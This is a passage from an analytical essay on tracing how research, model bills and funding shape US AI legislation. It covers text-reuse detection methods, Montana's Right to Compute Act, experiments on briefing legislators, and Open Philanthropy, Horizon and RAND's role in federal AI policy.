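Many studies of legislation instead use local alignment, which Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published in 1981 as a method for matching genetic sequences. It finds the best-matching passages in two documents, even if a few words are changed, missing or added. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislation* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2015) introduced the method to political science to follow proposals from one congressional bill to another. *The Legislative Influence Detector* (Burgess, Giraudy and colleagues, 2016) applied it to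 the states. The tool it describes, the one on DSSG's page, adds two points for each matching word and subtracts one for each mismatch or gap. An exact copy of the 20-word definition scores 40, and the copy with "solely" scores 37.

| Invented definition | Three-word sequences shared | Alignment score | Covers software that ranks applicants for a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 18 of 18 | 40 | Yes |
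| "Solely" replaces "partly" | 15 of 18 | 37 | No |
| Reworded | 1 of 18 | 6 | Yes |

Alignment is slow, so the tool first picks the 100 documents most similar to the one being checked and aligns only those. Its database held more than 500,000 state bills and 2,400 model bills. It found an almost perfect match between a 2015 Wisconsin bill that banned most abortions after the 19th week and a 2012 Louisiana bill, with differences such as "16" for "sixteen".

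DSSG found a decent set of matches only among scores over 100. Each matching word adds two points, so a score that high requires more than 50 matching words. A legislator could copy the definition that determines whom a law covers, and the match could still score well below 100.

Bills also share a great deal of standard language, such as the formula that opens an act. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, reduce a match's score according to how ordinary its vocabulary is:

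adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to 1,000 randomly chosen matches)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1. A match with a raw score of 100 would fall to 40 with an average similarity of 0.6, but only to 90 with an average of 0.1. Linder and colleagues compared about 225 million pairs of bills from 2008 to 2015, and only 1.3 million (0.6 per cent) had raw scores above 100.

They also checked the method against lists of related bills from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Pairs with high scores were very likely to appear on the same list, but most pairs on the same list had low scores. A long match is therefore good evidence that two bills propose similar policy, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that they don't. In process-tracing terms, unusual shared wording can come close to smoking-gun evidence of copying, but it isn't a hoop test, because a proposal can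 be borrowed without it.

### Model bills before the AI boom

Much of the early research concerned the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation of state legislators, with some corporate members, that publishes model bills favouring limited government and free markets. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, by Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, compared nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC proposals with state bills from 1995 to 2013. In a 2014 article, Hertel-Fernandez found that legislators relied more on ALEC's text when they had little staff or time to write their own.

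The same seems to hold when states copy from each other. Gray and co-authors (2018) studied 12 policies that spread across the states between 1982 and 2014, and found that less professional legislatures, which have fewer resources, copied more from earlier adopters. Both findings fit the idea of a legislative subsidy, since ready-made text saves the most work for an ally who has nobody to write it.

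The best-known count of copied bills comes from a 2019 investigation by *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity. The reporters compared nearly a million bills with known model legislation. They found that legislators had introduced, over eight years, more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model texts. More than 2,100 of these became law. ALEC's models accounted for nearly 2,900 of the bills and more than 600 of the laws. Companies, trade associations and advocacy groups on both the left and the right supplied the models for the others.

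A search of this kind needs a model text to start from, and many groups share their drafts only with friendly legislators. In *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws*, Burgess, Giraudy and Adar describe LobbyBack, a system that tries to solve this problem by finding clusters of bills with common wording and generating the text they seem to be based on. But a cluster can also form when several states copy the first state's bill, so the system can generate a template that no lobbyist wrote.

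### Three model bills on AI

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) searched 1,804 state and federal AI bills, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, for text from three model bills. The ACLU and Brown University released the study, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, in January 2026. Workday, a human resources software company, reportedly wrote one of the model bills, which became public only when the news site The Record published it in March 2024. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law released another, the Online Civil Rights Act, in December 2023. ALEC finalised the third, its Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, in August 2024.

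The software compared sentences of at least ten words by counting the characters someone would have to insert or delete to turn one into the other. It treated two sentences as a match if they were at least 80 per cent similar. The invented definition with "solely" would score about 96 per cent. Pham and colleagues called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a match in the bill.

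| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the similar bills appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5, Illinois 2, New York 2, Massachusetts 2, Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3, California 2, New York 1, Washington 1, Oklahoma 1, Rhode Island 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana 1, North Carolina 1, Texas 1, Utah 1 |

These figures come from the study's charts. Its written account of the Workday results implies only six similar bills: five of the six that The Record had identified, and one from Oklahoma. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), an article published the same day as the study, counts all six and the Oklahoma bill, for a total of seven.

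Even with the higher Workday figure, the three models match at most 25 bills, or 1.4 per cent of the sample. This count understates borrowing, because there are many other model bills and a bill that copied only one definition or duty would not have ten matching sentences. The researchers also shortened 245 long bills to the passages around AI-related keywords, keeping 23 per cent of the words on average, so the software could have missed copied text elsewhere in those bills.

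The closest match is between the Lawyers' Committee's model and the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2024. The bill follows the model almost sentence by sentence but omits its part on data security. The bill was openly based on the model, so nobody disputes the source. Congress did not pass the bill.

The dates make other matches harder to interpret. Four bills from 2023 resemble the Lawyers' Committee's model, although the group didn't publish it until December of that year. Their sponsors may have seen an early draft, or the group and the sponsors may have used the same older privacy bills. The researchers analysed only the latest version of each bill, so legislators may also have added the wording later. Pham and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the three Workday matches from 2023. Workday may have shared its template privately or based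 it on existing bills.

They also suggest that press coverage and opposition may have contributed to the fall in Workday matches from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. There are too few matches, and the 2025 data are too incomplete, to test this. The ACLU also has a stake in the subject because it endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act.

The number of such texts is growing. The Transparency Coalition, a non-profit that campaigns for disclosure about AI systems and their training data, publishes its own model bills. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds* turns the guidelines in one of the institute's research reports into separate pieces of statutory text on the systems that choose what people see online. This is an unusually direct route from university research to legislation. But the institute says its components aren't a stand-alone bill,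 and a bill that used just one of them would probably fall below Pham and colleagues' threshold.

### Copying from one state to another

For her 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Eunji Emily Kim compared the full texts of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. She found that legislators often reintroduced their own state's bills in a later session or filed duplicates within the same session. Across states, she found similar rhetoric but only limited reuse of text from one session to the next. She concludes that similar wording often reflects legislative routine and signalling rather than the direct spread of a policy.

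*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a paper for the April 2026 meeting of the Midwest Political Science Association, covers the same years and a similar number of bills. It reports that copying between states is rare and mostly confined to definitions, while repetition within a state is common. The total number of matching pairs can therefore overstate how far a proposal has spread, because one sponsor who keeps introducing similar bills can produce several matches even if no other state takes up the proposal.

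These results seem to conflict with accounts of states borrowing freely from one another, such as Brennen's finding that most of the 14 chatbot laws of early 2026 build on two earlier ones. This is partly because those laws came after the period that both studies cover. States can also adopt the same duty in their own words, and a text comparison might not detect a similarity that someone reading the laws would notice.

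Definitions are a special case because many come from the same source. In 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, revised its definition of an AI system. The new version describes a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. EU law, Colorado law and many state bills use close variants.

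Montana's 2025 law on computing follows the OECD's wording closely but changes "machine-based" to "machine learning-based". On its face, this small edit excludes software that works entirely from rules its programmers wrote.

### Who wrote the right to compute?

That law is the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). It applies to government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes and infringe their rights to property and free expression. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest, which is close to the strictest test American courts apply to laws that limit constitutional rights. ALEC has a model bill with the same name, and anyone who didn't check the dates might assume that Montana copied it.

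The evidence suggests that Montana's bill influenced ALEC's model. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, had already sponsored a 2023 law protecting Bitcoin mining, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* recounts. He introduced the computing bill on 24 January 2025, and the governor signed it on 16 April, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The original version, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), already opened with the statement about innovation and prosperity that also opens ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*. Morabito (2026), writing for ALEC in *State AI Policy Toolkit*, says that Montana's law "helped inspire" the model.

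Zolnikov's original bill required shutdown capabilities for critical infrastructure under AI control. Montana's legislators replaced that requirement with a duty to have a risk management policy. ALEC's model, as Morabito describes it, refers to risk management, so it follows the amended text. Montana's Act refers to the rights to "acquire, possess, and protect property", whereas ALEC's summary has "acquire, process, and protect", which looks like a copying mistake.

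A shared mistake suggests copying because two drafters are unlikely to make the same one independently. Montana's Act cites an AI standard called "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently an error for ISO/IEC 42001. A later bill with the same wrong number would almost certainly derive from Montana's text.

ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act also seems to have followed a state law. It would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a learning laboratory, both of which Utah had established by statute in early 2024, months before ALEC finalised the model. If the Utah match in Pham and colleagues' data is this law, the law is probably the model's source, not a copy of it. ALEC doesn't always write its own models. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025) reports that ALEC's legislative and private-sector members voted that July to adopt a bill the Alliance had drafted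 against special taxes on AI.

In the computing case, ALEC contributed by promoting Montana's text elsewhere. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* states that the New Hampshire bill builds on ALEC's model. This is evidence of influence, though ALEC Action has an interest in the credit. State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* describes Ohio's bill as including the risk management duty, which makes it more like Montana's final text than the original version. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* adds South Dakota to the states considering such bills and reports that one in Idaho did not get past committee.

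Wording alone may not show whether these legislators worked from Montana's law or ALEC's model. *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*, on the R Street Institute's website, calls the two "essentially identical". A researcher would need emails, drafting files or the sponsors' own accounts to find out which one the legislators used.

### Shared ancestors and reworded ideas

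Montana's Act is meant to restrain AI regulation, but some of its text comes from two laws that impose a great deal of it. Its definition of critical AI leaves out systems that perform "a narrow procedural task" or improve the result of "a previously completed human activity". The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses nearly the same phrases for systems it excludes from its high-risk category. Montana's Act also exempts calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters and similar tools in a list much like the one in Colorado's AI Act. The phrases probably reached Montana through other states' bills on high-risk AI. A similarity score can't show that the laws sharing this wording have opposed aims.

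Reworded passages remain the hardest to trace. *Tracing the Genealogies of Ideas with Large Language Model Embeddings* (2024) reports that when text reuse methods detect a direct quotation, they are nearly certain to be right, but that they are limited in detecting paraphrase and indirect influence. It proposes adding sentence embeddings, which represent each sentence as a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Embeddings could link the think tank's invented definition to the reworded one. However, drafters working independently on the same problem will also write sentences with similar meanings, so searching by meaning would produce more false leads than searching for identical words.

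Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, says that he has argued for a "right to compute" in a broad sense for 34 years and that he wasn't involved in writing Montana's bill. Zolnikov may have taken the idea from Thierer's work, from someone who had read it, or from his own earlier law on Bitcoin mining. If he took only the idea from Thierer, comparing the bill with Thierer's writing won't show that he did.

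## Surveys of lawmakers and field experiments

Even when a law's wording clearly matches a piece of research, lawmakers might have passed much the same law without it. An experiment can test whether research influences a group of officials, though not whether it influenced any one of them. Researchers randomly choose which officials receive a piece of research, then compare their actions with those of officials who didn't receive it. If the groups are large enough, they should be similar in every other way, including how sympathetic they already were. This removes the selection problem that weakens most other evidence of influence.

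### Emails to legislators about AI

In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff partnered with an AI think tank to email every US state legislator's office, more than 7,300 of them. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports the results. One group of offices received factual information about AI, with a fact sheet. Another received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. The control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each group's emails came in two versions, one emphasising technological competition and the other ethics, for six versions in total. All of them invited legislators to a webinar.

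The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link to further material, registered for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent, but the difference between the two was not meaningful. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others.

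Legislators in both parties were as interested in ethics as in competition, according to Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Offices engaged more in well-resourced legislatures and in states that had not yet legislated on AI. The researchers point out that the legislatures with the least access to information are therefore also the hardest to reach.

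The experiment used link clicks to test how to get a legislator's attention, which matters for agenda setting but comes well before uptake. An aide may open a link out of curiosity, or to prepare a case against the think tank's position, and the legislator may never see the page. The emails didn't ask anyone to support a particular bill, so there were no votes to compare. The control email was also a weak comparison, since most people would find facts or stories about AI more interesting than an organisation's description of itself.

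Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) measured an outcome closer to policymaking by asking 496 state legislators how far they supported measures against food deserts, areas with few shops selling healthy food. In a randomised online experiment, some legislators read a story about an individual and others a story about a community, with or without a map of the problem across the country. The map seemed to affect support only when it accompanied the individual's story. The effect of evidence may therefore depend on the story presented with it, and testing the two separately can miss this. But legislators can state support in an online survey without having to act on it.

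### What legislators say about their sources

The Schiffs and Robin Jacobson followed the email experiment with a survey, which they combined with four case studies in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They received answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, about 2 per cent of those they contacted in December 2021. Nobody from California or Texas took part, and Republicans were overrepresented. Those who answered were probably also more interested in AI policy than their colleagues.

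The survey asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. One group combined academic researchers with think tanks, so the answers can't show whether legislators preferred researchers or think tanks. On AI policy in general, Democrats ranked this group second on average and Republicans ranked it third. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked it second. The parties differed much more over private companies, which Republicans ranked one standard deviation higher than Democrats.

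Sixty-five per cent of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI than to wait, with no reliable difference between the parties. But the parties differed on how to regulate it. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans.

The case studies cover laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022. Jacobson and her co-authors argue that AI bills drew support from both parties when sponsors presented the problem as new and general, such as a lack of transparency, but divided the parties when sponsors linked AI to an existing dispute, especially over race. Illinois legislators from both parties backed a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, but some Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race.

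Idaho's 2019 law covers software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that such tools were free of bias. When opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, the sponsor dropped the requirement but kept a duty to open the tools to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. The director of the American Bail Coalition was central to drafting and amending it. The coalition represents bail insurance companies, which lose business when courts release people without bail. The director told the committee that academics could work on the question of bias if the tools were open. This looks more like a legislative subsidy from an industry that wanted to restrain a competitor than uptake of research on algorithmic fairness.

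In Colorado, no academics testified on a 2021 bill about insurers' use of algorithms, and it passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics testified for a bill limiting facial recognition, and it won some Republican support. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that academic witnesses can help keep a bill bipartisan. They may be right, but these two bills can't establish it. Ten insurance associations opposed the first bill or sought major changes to it, while only two witnesses opposed the second, which restricted police and schools rather than a private industry. All four cases in their study are bills that became law, so they can't show how often academics testified for bills that failed.

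### What predicts state AI laws

Statistical studies of which states pass AI laws also cover bills that fail. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) examined 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. They used event history analysis, the method Mintrom had used to study school choice. States were less likely to adopt an AI law when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues think legislators didn't want to appear to promote a technology that voters blamed for job losses. There was weaker evidence that states where Democrats controlled the whole government were somewhat more likely to adopt one.

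The economic result calls for caution. The model uses the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so the effect of inflation can't be separated from the effects of other national changes over such a short period. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short. In some of the models of individual votes, legislators were more likely to support AI bills when the economy was weak, which is hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation.

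Party mattered more in those 32 final-passage votes, but only on some bills. On bills to protect consumers from misuse of AI, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8 per cent for Democrats and 84 per cent for Republicans. Both figures are high because most bills that reach a final vote pass. There was no clear party difference on other AI bills, many of which promoted economic development.

Whether a neighbouring or ideologically similar state had an AI law made no reliable difference to whether a state adopted one. In the Niskanen Center interview *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi said states weren't yet passing copycat laws but predicted that more would. The chatbot laws of early 2026 fit that prediction. He also named consumer groups and large technology companies as the main policy entrepreneurs behind the two kinds of bill, but this was his impression, and the statistical models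 didn't include either group's activity.

*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) finds that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states lead on AI legislation. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) identifies 3,124 state AI bills and classifies one in four as purely procedural, meaning they only set up task forces, studies or reports. A model that treats every AI law alike counts a study committee the same as a ban. A more important limit for tracing influence is that these studies mostly measure the conditions in which states legislate. Without also measuring who received which analysis, researchers cannot tell whether a wealthy Democratic state with many AI laws got them from professors, lobbyists or its own staff.

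### Briefings on pending bills

In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Adam Zelizer (2018) randomly assigned state legislators to receive policy research about pending proposals. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he said he did this while working for a caucus in a Southern legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators, each of whom heard about four bills chosen at random. The briefings raised cosponsorship (publicly signing on to a bill) by about 5 percentage points. This was an increase of about 60 per cent, because fewer than one legislator in ten normally cosponsored such a bill.

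In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) then ran four experiments in two states between 2016 and 2018 to test whether lobbyists could do the same.

| Experiment | Legislators | Who supplied the information | How | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Southern state | 81 | A veterans' advocate or a legislative staffer | Meeting | Cosponsoring a bill |
| 2, Northern state | 210 | A private college's lobbyist | Email | Tweeting support for a budget item |
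| 3, same state, next year | 206 | The same lobbyist | Email and post | Tweeting support for a budget item |
| 4, same state | 196 | The president of a colleges' association | Email | Tweeting support for student aid |

None of the lobbyists had a measurable effect. In the first experiment, the advocate and the staffer gave the same information about the same set of veterans' bills. The staffer raised cosponsorship by about 4 percentage points, while the advocate made no difference. The staffer's figure is adjusted because some of the bills assigned to the staffer were unusually popular. Camp and colleagues conclude that nonpartisan staff may be more credible than outside advocates.

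This is plausible, but the comparison involves one staffer and one advocate, so personal skill could explain the difference just as well as their positions could. The staffer had also taken part in the earlier experiment, where Zelizer says he held the meetings himself. If Zelizer was the staffer, the successful messenger was a political scientist who knew the research unusually well.

The second and third experiments better isolate the effect of written research, because the control group received the same request to tweet without the one-page report. But only about 2 or 3 per cent of legislators tweeted support, and tweets are a poor measure of a budget negotiation. All four experiments took place after the main content of the bills had been settled. They tested whether information wins new supporters, and the poor results for lobbyists are what Hall and Deardorff would expect. They did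 not test whether an ally still drafting a bill will accept a clause.

Other experiments suggest that the setting matters as well as the source. Camp and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which lobbyists increased legislators' public support for an education budget item by 12 percentage points, but only when they took the legislators' staff to dinner instead of meeting the staff in the capitol. A think tank that judges its influence by the quality of its reports may underestimate the importance of personal contact.

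### Mayors, congressional offices and city departments

The strongest evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments run there with an association of municipalities. In the first, 764 officials from 579 municipalities could give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to learn what a study of early childhood programmes had found. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most officials who learned the results changed their estimates of what such a programme would achieve, giving more weight to larger studies, but about a quarter made no change.

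The second experiment measured actual policy. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters. The presenter described trials in which such letters had increased payment, and mayors received a printed summary. In the control group, 32 per cent of municipalities were using some form of reminder 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session raised the chance of using reminders by 10 percentage points.

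Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised adoption by about 4 percentage points, which is still a good result for a short talk. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation to send letters, without any research behind it, might have worked as well.

Max Crowley and colleagues tested a programme that matches researchers with US congressional offices working on child and family policy. In their study, published in 2021, they randomly assigned nearly a hundred offices to take part or not. Staff in the participating offices later placed more value on research as a way of understanding issues, and those offices introduced more legislation that referred to research. The first result comes close to measuring conceptual use, which other methods mostly miss. The second is harder to interpret, because a bill can refer to research simply by ordering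 an evaluation.

Even officials who have tested a measure themselves often fail to adopt it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) followed up 73 randomised trials of small changes to letters, emails and similar messages, which 67 US city departments had run between 2015 and 2019. By 2021 the departments had adopted something from only 27 per cent of the trials.

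The strength of the evidence made little difference. Departments adopted 30 per cent of the measures that had clearly worked and 25 per cent of those that had no effect or a negative one. Researchers and practitioners the team surveyed had expected 47 per cent for the first group and 11 per cent for the second. Adoption varied much more with whether the trial had changed an existing message, in which case the rate was 67 per cent, or created a new one, in which case it was 12 per cent. Departments made their own decisions about adoption, so this part of the study shows a correlation, not an experimental effect.

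DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern among electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so they think inertia is a better explanation than cost. A department that sends a letter every year can keep the new wording without deciding again, but someone has to choose to send a new letter again. If legislatures work similarly, a scholar may have a better chance of amending a bill already moving than of starting a new one. But the education departments that borrowed from TeachAI had little existing guidance to revise, so inertia probably matters less when an office has to produce a document anyway.

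### What officials value and what changes their behaviour

Officials generally say they value research, and the Brazilian officials' willingness to give something up for it is some evidence that they mean it. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2021) describes a survey experiment in which American state and local policymakers were shown established expert findings on several policy debates. They moved towards the evidence even when it challenged their party's usual position. This is more encouraging than Weiss's view that research rarely changes minds once a debate has become partisan, although changing an answer in a private survey is much easier than breaking with colleagues in a recorded vote.

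Legislators who rank academics highly in a survey may still not act on research when action depends on other people. The ranking doesn't commit them to anything, and they have many other reasons for acting. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state lawmakers take their priorities from both local constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans in their own states influence them most. In the experiments, research had the clearest effect on policy when one official could adopt an inexpensive measure that hardly anyone opposed.

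Who delivers information also seems to matter more than surveys about types of sources suggest, and colleagues may be especially persuasive. Rutgers (2024) cites earlier findings that legislators with scientific training often serve as trusted sources for other members. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that some Democratic state legislators use a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators" to share and adapt bill language and compare notes on industry lobbying. A professor whose clause reaches one member might influence legislation in several states through the group.

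There seems to be little research on where legislative aides get legal advice about AI, or how often they ask AI tools for it. An aide who asks a chatbot to define "automated decision system" could put a scholar's wording into a bill without knowing its source. Interviewers would miss this influence because the aide would truthfully say they had never read the scholar's work.

### From tax letters to AI statutes

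The effect found in Brazil would probably be much smaller for contested AI laws. Hjort and colleagues chose tax reminder letters partly because they were cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial. A mayor can adopt them alone, and no industry loses money when people pay their taxes on time. An AI statute needs a majority in each chamber and usually a governor's signature, and the companies it covers can hire lobbyists. The family policy work by Crowley's team is a somewhat closer comparison because it involved a legislature, but most offices don't face organised opposition to using research on children.

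The research on reminder letters also differs from research on AI laws, because several trials had measured how much the letters increased tax payments. Most AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, so scholars who propose one usually have to rely on analogy, legal reasoning and predictions about how companies will respond. Legislators who accept a measured effect can still disagree about policy, but with AI they can also reasonably dispute the predicted effects.

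None of these experiments isolates legal analysis from other information. The college lobbyist's reports come closest, because they covered the programme's place in the state code, its legislative history and its relation to federal law. But they also included claims about funding and jobs, and all of their content supported spending that would benefit the lobbyist's employer. The lack of any effect on tweets is therefore very weak evidence of whether a law professor's memo would persuade a legislator to narrow a definition or add an exemption.

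Researchers could run a direct test by sending some sponsors of AI bills a memo on a specific legal weakness, such as a duty that might violate the First Amendment, and then checking whether they amended that provision more often than sponsors who received nothing. A change in statutory text is much closer to instrumental use than a click or a tweet, and it would be easy to check in the published versions of each bill.

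Legislators share what they receive. If a sponsor in the treatment group posted the memo in a group chat, sponsors in the control group would read it too, and the experiment would underestimate the memo's effect. Assigning whole states to one group or the other would reduce this problem but limit the sample to 50. Suppose that 20 per cent of states would fix the provision anyway and the memo raised this to 30 per cent. With 25 states in each group, the expected difference of 10 percentage points would be smaller than its standard error of about 12 points, so researchers usually could not distinguish a real effect of that size from chance.

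## Funding, fellowships and claims of influence

Researchers running an experiment can randomly choose which officials receive a briefing. In ordinary politics, someone has to pay for the analysis and get it to the people writing the law. Grant records, staff lists and lobbying registers show who paid for it and who delivered it. These records are good evidence of whose work officials were likely to hear, but much weaker evidence that the work changed their decisions.

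### Fellows in congressional offices

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists in the offices drafting AI bills. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funded the specialists through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays fellows' salaries while they work in government, as a 1970 law allows.

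The three senators leading the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for two congressional committees and three federal departments.

Moskovitz had invested in the AI company Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said fellows shouldn't draft legislation on subjects where their backers could gain. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that the network's focus on future catastrophes would distract lawmakers from present harms such as bias, and that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition.

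Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, didn't screen fellows for their beliefs and didn't direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. However, it had said in a Google document last updated in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity. One senator's office said its fellow worked under senior staff, and another said its fellow did little on AI. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan.

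The placements are well documented, but Politico didn't identify any provision that a fellow wrote. The companies also disagreed on licensing, which OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to adopt and a co-founder of Anthropic publicly opposed.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Also in 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The Horizon Institute for Public Service still places fellows, and its call for applicants, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, mentions a community of more than 85 fellows and alumni across all its fields.

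Open Philanthropy gave far more to think tanks. Most of the figures below come from Politico. The *RAND Corporation* page from Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation, records the October 2023 gift, and Good Ventures also lists the 2025 gift.

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | 2019 | $55 million |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million |
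| Horizon, first group of fellows | 2022 | nearly $3 million |
| RAND, risks from advanced AI | April 2023 | $5.5 million |
| RAND, biosecurity | May 2023 | $10 million |
| RAND, several initiatives | October 2023 | $10.5 million |
| RAND, several initiatives | May 2025 | $2.5 million |

CSET got nearly all of its money from this foundation. RAND takes in several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government, so it would have less to lose by displeasing the foundation. Politico also reported a $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation later co-sponsored a California bill on frontier models.

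A government can also hire the analyst. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET. Records obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university. He helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in a 2025 letter Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. Buchanan says he complied with every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. Anthropic's letter is consistent with his account, since a company can endorse a policy it had no part in making.

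### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in that section. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated Politico's account in a hostile letter to RAND in September 2024. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before the signing.

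RAND has never denied being involved, and told Politico that it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, a spokesperson said that Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive, had "no role" in crafting the order, and that RAND's researchers had supplied expertise when policymakers asked for it. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Matheny told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action due the next week. These statements are compatible, because RAND's staff could have contributed without Matheny writing anything himself.

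This is stronger evidence than a list of placements or grants. Both sides agree that RAND contributed before the order came out, and they disagree mainly about how much. In Politico's report, as quoted by Liberty Nation, an AI researcher distinguished between helping an administration carry out its own priorities and being the first to recommend key provisions, which the researcher called an "influence operation". By that standard, RAND's own account is enough to establish influence on some provisions. Measuring how much would require the dated drafts. If a RAND draft contained the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 computing operations before any White House document did, that would be strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the threshold came from RAND.

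RAND told Politico that its rules prevent funders from affecting its conclusions. Matheny had been urging people in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement associated with Open Philanthropy, to seek government jobs since at least 2017, six years before the RAND grants in the table. The foundation's money is more likely to have helped people who already held these views do more work than to have changed RAND's advice. This resembles an indirect legislative subsidy, in which a foundation pays analysts whose work saves sympathetic officials time. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so RAND's contribution to it lasted less than fifteen months as federal policy.

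### Company money in universities

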